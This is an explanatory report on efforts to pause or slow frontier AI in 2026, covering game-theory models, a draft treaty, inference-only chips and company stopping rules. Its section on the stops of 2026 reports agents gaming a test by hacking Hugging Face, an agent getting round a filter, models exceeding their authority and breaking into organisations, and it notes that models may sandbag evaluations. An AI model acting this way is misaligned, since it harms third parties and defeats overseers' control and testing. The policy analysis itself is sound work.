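On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". They also believe that competition pressures every company and country not to slow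 down alone, so they ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing all the leading developers.

The statement asks for tools to slow down, not for a slowdown, so someone could sign it while hoping the tools are never used. It names no danger sign that would trigger their use, and no signatory promises to stop if others do. Some signatories went further when commenting in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must therefore coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

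Company leaders have been vaguer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neither remark commits OpenAI to anything if its rivals slow down.

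The clearest statements of this position come from outside the AI companies. The ten-year chip plan depends on a reciprocal pause by America and China. Semafor reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause.

### Two games

Whether a reciprocal halt can work depends on what each side would want to do once it was sure the other had stopped. Game theorists distinguish two cases, shown below with illustrative payoffs (higher is better).

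| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival stops, a side gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, the side gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A promise to stop if the other side stops is worthless here unless someone can enforce it, because each side would want to break it if the other kept it.

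In the assurance game, racing alone is worse than a joint stop, perhaps because a side that races alone may lose control of what it builds and die with everyone else. Each side now wants to stop if the other stops, and to race if the other races. Let p be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stopping is therefore better only if

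4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

Two governments that both want a joint halt can still race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to stop. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down "only works if they believe the other guy is going to slow down".

Verification can help even if it makes neither side more trustworthy. Suppose each side would quickly discover cheating and resume its own work. Stopping alone might then be worth 1 instead of 0, because the side that stopped would lose less ground, and racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3. If the other side stops with probability p, stopping is now worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 2, so a side should stop if it thinks p is greater than one-third.

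Fast detection can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the sides play it repeatedly. Three of the chip plan's researchers make this argument in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. With the payoffs above, a cheater gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round because the agreement has collapsed, while a side that keeps the agreement gets 3 every round. Keeping the agreement is better if each round matters at least half as much to that side as the round before. The researchers admit that American and Chinese leaders may not be that patient.

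Even for patient players, the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating only if the game will continue. If a cheater could build superintelligence before its rival noticed, the game would end after one round. Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating before even the fastest secret project could build superintelligence.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model of two rival firms that produces similar results. When trust between the firms is low, they always race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

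Companies in one country can stop together more easily than countries can, because their government can require them all to stop. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that America could temporarily require its companies to use all their computing power for inference (running existing models) and none for training. No government has authority over both America and China, so each would have to check for itself whether the other had stopped, and retaliate if it had not.

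### When a pause is in a state's interest

Critics of a moratorium usually assume that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a May 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues worked out when that assumption fails.

They model two states that each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that safely wins the race to superintelligence gets 1. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be far more than 1. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base loosely on surveys of experts. If a state that paused wins, there is no risk of catastrophe, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, σ. When σ is small, the faster state is almost sure to win.

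Take two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but so does its exposure to disaster. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6.

Pausing is much less attractive if the rival is already racing. It reduces a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The rival will then probably win, so the total risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing is the better reply only if C exceeds about 8.9.

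Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, in which it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. The result changes if one state has a large lead. The table applies the researchers' formulas to an even race and to one the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Stable outcome | C in an even race | C with a 90% leader |
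|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A large lead makes it easier to reach a pause that doesn't depend on trust, because the leader has room to be careful. But it also creates a range of situations in which the follower uses the leader's restraint to try to overtake it.

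A smaller prize for winning also makes pausing easier. When W is 0.7 and the race is even, the limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. They see only limited room for one now, but conclude that growing fear of AI may bring one closer than people assume.

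The model's biggest weakness is that even when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence and wins. It therefore describes a choice between careful and careless development, rather than a halt in which nobody wins. It also assumes that pausing removes all the risk. If a pause only reduced the risk to 10%, and slowed a state by a third as much, the same method would make a joint pause in an even race stable only if C were above about 2.5, instead of 1.6.

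The evidence that governments are coming to see C as large is thin. Much of it is open letters, polls of Americans, and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, which reveal little about what Chinese leaders think. The researchers admit that states are not single minds, and that adding more competitors would probably make a pause harder. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement. These weaknesses don't affect the algebra, which shows that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but the model can't tell us which game America and China are actually playing.

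### A draft treaty

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 describes a reciprocal halt in far more detail. America and China would run it through an executive council and recruit as many other countries as possible. The researchers estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only America and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

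The central rule limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was among the best of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

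To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical speeds they would take roughly four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger. But they could reach the lower limit in about two weeks, so some runs that needed approval could escape notice.

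Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might reduce the need for inspections.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computing power. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after five years a training run at the upper limit would achieve what now takes 32 times as much computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that progress in one doesn't undo limits on another. The draft would prohibit research that advances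 towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Officials would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

A developer could also improve a model's results by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, rather than during training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines the draft's limits in light of this possibility.

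Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would end America's lead, expose some sensitive information to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and they propose introducing it in stages.

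### Chips that can run models but not train them

The ten-year plan of October 2026 relies more on hardware. As factories switched to inference-only chips, governments would phase out the older chips that can train frontier models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, explains in Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not.

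In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the design and weights of one approved model into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon replaces the one they contain. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

The strict version also closes a loophole. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning consists of running a model while it attempts tasks. Ordinary inference chips could do that part, leaving a much smaller number of training chips to update the weights, but a chip with fixed weights can't run the updated model.

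The plan depends on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Fithian thinks a few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

Governments would have less control over the chips that people already own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of manufacturing inference-only chips as medium and expects it to take one to four years. It also warns that people could easily adapt some of today's inference chips for training. Until chips that are harder to adapt arrive, governments would have to find and monitor the existing ones, much as under the draft treaty. Mint accepts that a pause might not last without a thorough census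 of those chips. It also warns that companies whose models were already on the market could become monopolists, protected from new competitors.

### Cheating

Both plans would fail if a country could secretly train a much better model. The main reply is that cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale. One person training a small model on one computer may be undetectable, but the chip plan's researchers think that training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheater would have to convince the world that all those chips were doing something else. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

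This is a strong reply for the first few years. But people could use existing models to help invent better algorithms, even on chips that can't train anything. Suppose a cheater needs 200,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After five years the cheater would need 6,250, which would be much easier to hide. The researchers acknowledge this problem, so they make the length of the pause depend on how fast training becomes more efficient. The draft treaty tries to slow that progress by restricting research, but a small team working on algorithms is far harder to detect than a data centre.

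A lower limit would leave more time to respond if a country broke the agreement. In nuclear arms control, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to AI and argues that the last steps towards dangerous capabilities will be the fastest, because each model speeds up work on the next. This favours setting a low limit, as the draft treaty does, over freezing AI at the current frontier.

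Suspicion could also end an agreement even if nobody was cheating. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states that distrust the monitoring of chips could demand to see everything that runs on them. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors check that the chips have no power. Disconnection would be much easier to verify, but it would take away the economic benefits of running existing models, which are a large part of what makes either plan tolerable.

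### Surveillance

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. He said he used to favour narrower technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange.

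Hodak's objection is weak against a pause that covers only the biggest training runs. Governments would have to watch a limited number of data centres and chip factories, not what people do on their laptops. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that states could probably monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal effect on consumer hardware. Chip factories are also easy to watch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity records to confirm that one has shut down.

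The objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades. As algorithms improved, fewer chips would be enough to train a dangerous model, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips or accept a growing risk. Restricting research could slow this, but officials would have to question scientists about their work and decide which ideas they may pursue. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to accept intrusion into either research or computer ownership, and ought to say what limits they would set on it. Supporters of Hendrycks's indefinite pause would eventually face the same choice, even though monitoring would at first cover only the largest training runs.

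### The American lead and Chinese suspicion

Donald Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. He told reporters in September 2026 that America was ahead, that he wanted "to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". A reciprocal halt would also bind China.

America could still lose its lead under a joint halt, depending on where the limit was set. The draft treaty would prohibit American companies from training models that they can train today, while allowing Chinese companies to train up to the same limit. A freeze at the present frontier would preserve more of the lead, since American companies could keep running their best models on their larger stock of chips. But China would find a freeze less attractive because America would be giving up less.

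Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious of American calls for restraint. In his September essay calling for slower progress, Amodei also wrote that America and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. According to TechRadar, Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". To Chinese officials, a proposal to stop while America is ahead could easily look like an attempt to keep China behind. The chip plan could look even worse, because it relies on the same foreign suppliers that America and its allies have used to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

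The best reply is to make the terms equal and let China check them. Under the draft treaty, China would help govern the agreement and could verify American compliance independently. Under the chip plan, American companies would lose their supply of new training chips as well. Because America has more computing power, it would also give up more by complying. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might get China interested in a longer one. The temporary pause would be good evidence of sincerity, but Scher and colleagues estimate that America would have only about six months to find out whether it had worked.

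### Where the two governments stand

By December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to stop or slow the training of frontier AI, even on condition that the other did the same. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders would launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as wanting a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could sign such a protocol and still race each other to build frontier AI.

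They agreed on more specific arrangements when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about limiting superintelligence. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

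In November Bessent added that the two countries expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping them under human control. He also said the two should show how major countries could combine competition with responsible leadership. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported both remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). So by then the official American position was to cooperate on accidents and testing while continuing to compete on capability.

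The incident channel could build a little of the trust that an assurance game requires, but it would not let either country check what the other was training. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set it up, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former official at America's National Security Council, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

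## Stopping when a danger threshold is reached

A company can adopt its own stopping rule without waiting for America and China to agree. Under a conditional pause, it keeps building frontier AI until a test reveals a danger that its safeguards don't cover, then stops until they do. The rule is an attempt to settle in advance both what would make the company stop and what safeguards it must have while it builds.

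People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule. An optimist expects the safeguards to keep up, so that the company never has to stop, while a pessimist expects test results to require a stop fairly soon. They have agreed to settle their disagreement with evidence, which works only if they have also agreed on what counts as evidence and who judges it.

### The parts of the rule

Safety researchers discussed a simple version of this policy in 2023. A company tests whether its model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. If the model can do 80% of the steps with 80% reliability, the company stops making its models more capable until it can show that the risk won't arise.

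The danger here is a model that escapes its builder's control. Companies usually name a few others, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but a stopping rule covers only the dangers that someone has named.

A test records only what a model did when particular people asked it in a particular way. If the model fails to copy itself, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have known how to bring it out, or the model may have failed on purpose.

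The threshold has to be below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. Suppose capability on some scale doubles every d months and the company tests every k months. Capability can then grow by a factor of 2^(k/d) between tests. If it doubles every four months and the company tests every two, that factor is about 1.4, so the threshold should be no higher than about 71% of the dangerous level. If progress later speeds up and capability doubles every two months, the threshold should be no higher than 50%, and the original 71% would be too high.

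Someone also has to specify which safeguards would be enough. If the company leaves this until after it has stopped, it will be choosing the standard while every week of delay costs it money.

Who judges whether the threshold has been reached matters for the same reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause, and giving a board of experts the legal power to forbid the training of new models. Developers would also have to make a positive case for safety at set checkpoints before going on to the next stage, whereas under most conditional pauses work continues unless a test finds danger.

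What a company stops should depend on the danger. Withholding a release does not prevent a model from speeding up AI research inside the company. If the danger is theft, the company may have to stop before training, so that there is no model to steal.

### Waiting for a sign

When the open letter of March 2023 called for an immediate pause, some safety researchers argued for a conditional one instead. A later pause would let them study more powerful models, and everyone would have had more practice handling such models. They also thought a later pause might last longer, because people who had seen clearer signs of danger would be more willing to continue it.

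Their other reasons were political. Nearly everyone accepts that nobody should build a very dangerous system, so a conditional rule can win much wider support. It is also easier to introduce, because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. But once a model reaches the threshold, the company has to give up a great deal, and its investors and customers will urge it to reconsider.

Supporters of the conditional pause admitted that it was harder to explain than an immediate one and had more parts for companies to manipulate. Rivals could still catch up during the pause, and developers could still jump ahead when it ended.

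The most serious objection is that the trigger may come too late. Companies usually run their main tests after training a model, so a danger can arise during training, before the test meant to reveal it. Governments would be slower still, since treaties take years to negotiate. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that signs that safety was out of reach "may be sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that it should act as if it might be in that situation unless it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Under a danger threshold, by contrast, companies may keep building until a test finds danger.

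One reply is to set the threshold very low. That helps, but companies would then sometimes stop when there was little danger, and after a false alarm or two they would press for a higher threshold. If the threshold is so low that existing models exceed it, the conditional pause becomes an immediate one, much like the one the 2023 letter called for.

Even a well-timed test doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Some people would forbid any new system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Nobody can estimate the risk from a new kind of AI that precisely, so in practice their rule would halt development.

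### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic sorted models into levels, loosely based on those laboratories use to handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic said this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it was scaling too fast to follow the safety procedures. It allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

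The pledge gave everyone at the company who wanted larger models a reason to want safety work to succeed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the next level of safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards were ready, so the company didn't have to pause. A conditional pause should work like this most of the time.

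Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The company now lists its own plans separately from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

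Anthropic's reason was competition: if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses the advanced models it needs for safety research. This argument from a close rival has some force, because a pause by one of several equally advanced companies gains the world little time.

But the change defeats much of the pledge's purpose. The 2023 rule required the company to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards against a danger, whereas the new rule requires it to stop only if it also has a significant lead. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so that condition will seldom hold unless a few months counts as a significant lead. The new rule is also least likely to stop the company in a close race, when companies are hurrying and more likely to make mistakes.

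Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by an Anthropic customer, criticises the company's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. He calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will never slow down. The lead condition is less extreme, since Anthropic can meet it without anyone's cooperation, but it also makes safety depend on what competitors do.

A company makes a stopping rule in advance because it expects to be under pressure when the threshold is reached. If it can rewrite the rule under that pressure, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic could reply that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it. That is true, but the fact that a company can withdraw its promise supports the critics' view that the public needs more than voluntary promises.

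### A threshold that stopped nothing

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met one of its policy's thresholds. It did not pause.

The danger in this case is that AI will accelerate AI research beyond what people can follow. The policy's threshold has two versions. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company doesn't think its newest model is close to that. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic takes to mean two ordinary years' progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

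Anthropic relied on the second version. It based its decision on how fast it was progressing overall and on its expectations for later models, not on observations of its current ones. Acting on a forecast is a sensible answer to the objection that triggers come too late. Zinner points out that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

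Anthropic's earlier estimates had been very close to the threshold. In August the company said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

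METR then studied the company from the inside until late October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. This quantity is similar but not identical to the one in the policy, and because the range extends both below and above two, it can't establish which side of a threshold of two the company is on.

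Outsiders are in an even worse position to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence outsiders need to judge the danger could also increase it by helping others go faster.

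Anthropic's policy sets consequences for meeting the threshold. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better internal testing for ways around its safeguards. In its November filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

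These measures could reduce the risk considerably. But the original policy barred the company from passing a threshold without adequate safeguards, whereas under the revised policy it plans to take more precautions at a threshold while it carries on. The revised policy therefore addresses only what to do if frontier AI is built anyway.

### The stops of 2026

Companies nevertheless stopped some of their work several times in 2026, most dramatically after an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried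 it out.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it, or will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Some internal work on Astra, reinforcement learning before release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's decision to restart |
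| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | No length set in advance | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | The public release planned for October | No end date | No condition announced |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Anthropic's decision to resume |
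| Anthropic, releases | Weak protection against misuse | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better protection |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work |

Part of OpenAI's August stop came closest to following a rule set in advance. Its safety policy already required safeguards during development as well as before release for any model with a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach that level in hacking, and paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls. It acted before it was certain, as a good threshold rule requires. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model to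 selected customers with its hacking abilities restricted. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, looks more like a new judgement made after the Hugging Face attack.

The September pause was also a reaction to events. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got round a filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and then most other work on its best models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI had evidently resumed training by late November, when a newer model called GPT-6.2 Astra had a "High" rating for self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

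OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after a test revealed a danger, which is what a conditional pause is supposed to achieve. But the company seems to have decided case by case that the results were bad enough, without a numerical threshold that outsiders could have checked.

Anthropic's summer suspension was also a judgement made after the harm. It followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

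The release hold is more like a conditional pause, because Anthropic has said what would end it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the hold will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. But Anthropic hasn't said how good they have to be. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thought the company lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

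Only the delay to pretraining was not a response to an incident. Lotz reports that Amodei also ruled out any credible concern that an incident was about to happen. Anthropic's formal decision that it had met the threshold on 10 November can't have caused the delay, because Tech Trenches found that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic may, however, have expected to meet the threshold.

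Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The prospectus partly addresses this because, as the blogger acknowledges, a company risks legal trouble if it makes a false statement in one. His point that Anthropic alone will decide on the restart is stronger.

These stops are only weak evidence for conditional pauses as companies have written them, because most came after models had misbehaved. A company that judges each case as it arises can respond to dangers nobody listed in advance, such as hundreds of agents joining an attack. But it can also decide next time that the incident wasn't serious enough to justify stopping.

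### A waiting period for self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law govern some of these decisions. Two of his five principles would slow or stop development directly.

One proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Diario TI describes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei admits that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

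The wait would matter more as AI improved. Suppose developers must wait before using each model to help build the next, and can't build the next without it. A wait of 60 days would allow at most six generations a year, 90 days would allow four, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. While people do most of the research and a generation takes many months, even a 90-day wait changes little. If AI could build its successor in a week, a 60-day wait would greatly slow the process and give people time to examine each model.

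The rule limits how often models can help build better ones, but not how much better each can be. Six very large steps in a year could be more dangerous than 26 small ones. A company could also avoid the wait by training a series of models, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. And it could keep using older models for research during the wait, so progress would slow rather than stop.

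The exemption for safety work is necessary because the point of waiting is to find and fix problems. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher, so someone has to decide which purpose the work serves. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. The blogger quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei was arguing for legislation, which would answer part of this criticism if inspectors could see the records.

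### The power to block training

Amodei's other principle is closer to the original idea of a conditional pause. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a company from training or deploying a model that exceeded them without a matching improvement in safety and security. He prefers this to a limit on computing power. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes it as a power to temporarily halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

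This would be much better than a company's promise, because the company would no longer judge itself. AI Futures Project similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country create AI above a specified capability level. But the two most important terms in Amodei's rule, the threshold and the matching safeguard, are still undefined. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures and leaves them to an agency such as CAISSI, a government body that already works with Anthropic on testing.

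Leaving the figures to an agency is reasonable, since experts can revise them faster than a legislature can. But it also means that two people could both support the law even if one expects the agency to block the next generation of models and the other expects it to approve everything the companies are planning. To find out whether they agree, they would have to say which existing model, if any, the rule should have blocked, and why.

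Measuring a model before it exists is also a practical problem. An agency can test a finished model and forbid its deployment based on the results. To block training, it has to predict from smaller models what the finished one will be able to do, or test the model repeatedly during training and order the company to stop partway. Amodei's proposal that companies assess the risks each time they start training would help, but a model's abilities could still jump unexpectedly past both the forecast and the threshold.

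An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was far more precise but set a very high bar. According to Tech Trenches, only the US Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge for a halt. It would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill's threshold was based on harm, whereas Amodei's new proposal bases it on capability. By the time officials could prove that harm was imminent, a dangerous model might already have escaped or copied itself.

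Other proposals call for less than a halt at the threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research, then giving companies that exceed them incentives to shift resources to safety work instead of stopping. Anthropic has voluntarily begun something similar. It has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Companies can accept such a shift more easily than a halt, but if safety work still falls behind, they will build the dangerous model anyway.

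### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed two limits. The first would cap how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The second is a series of capability thresholds, and a developer could pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

The second limit is an ordinary conditional pause, but the first goes further. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Showing that a model was aligned would therefore not be enough to permit building it. This is an important concession from a company that wants to keep building smarter AI, because most defences of continued building treat alignment as the main problem.

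OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)].

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two words, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

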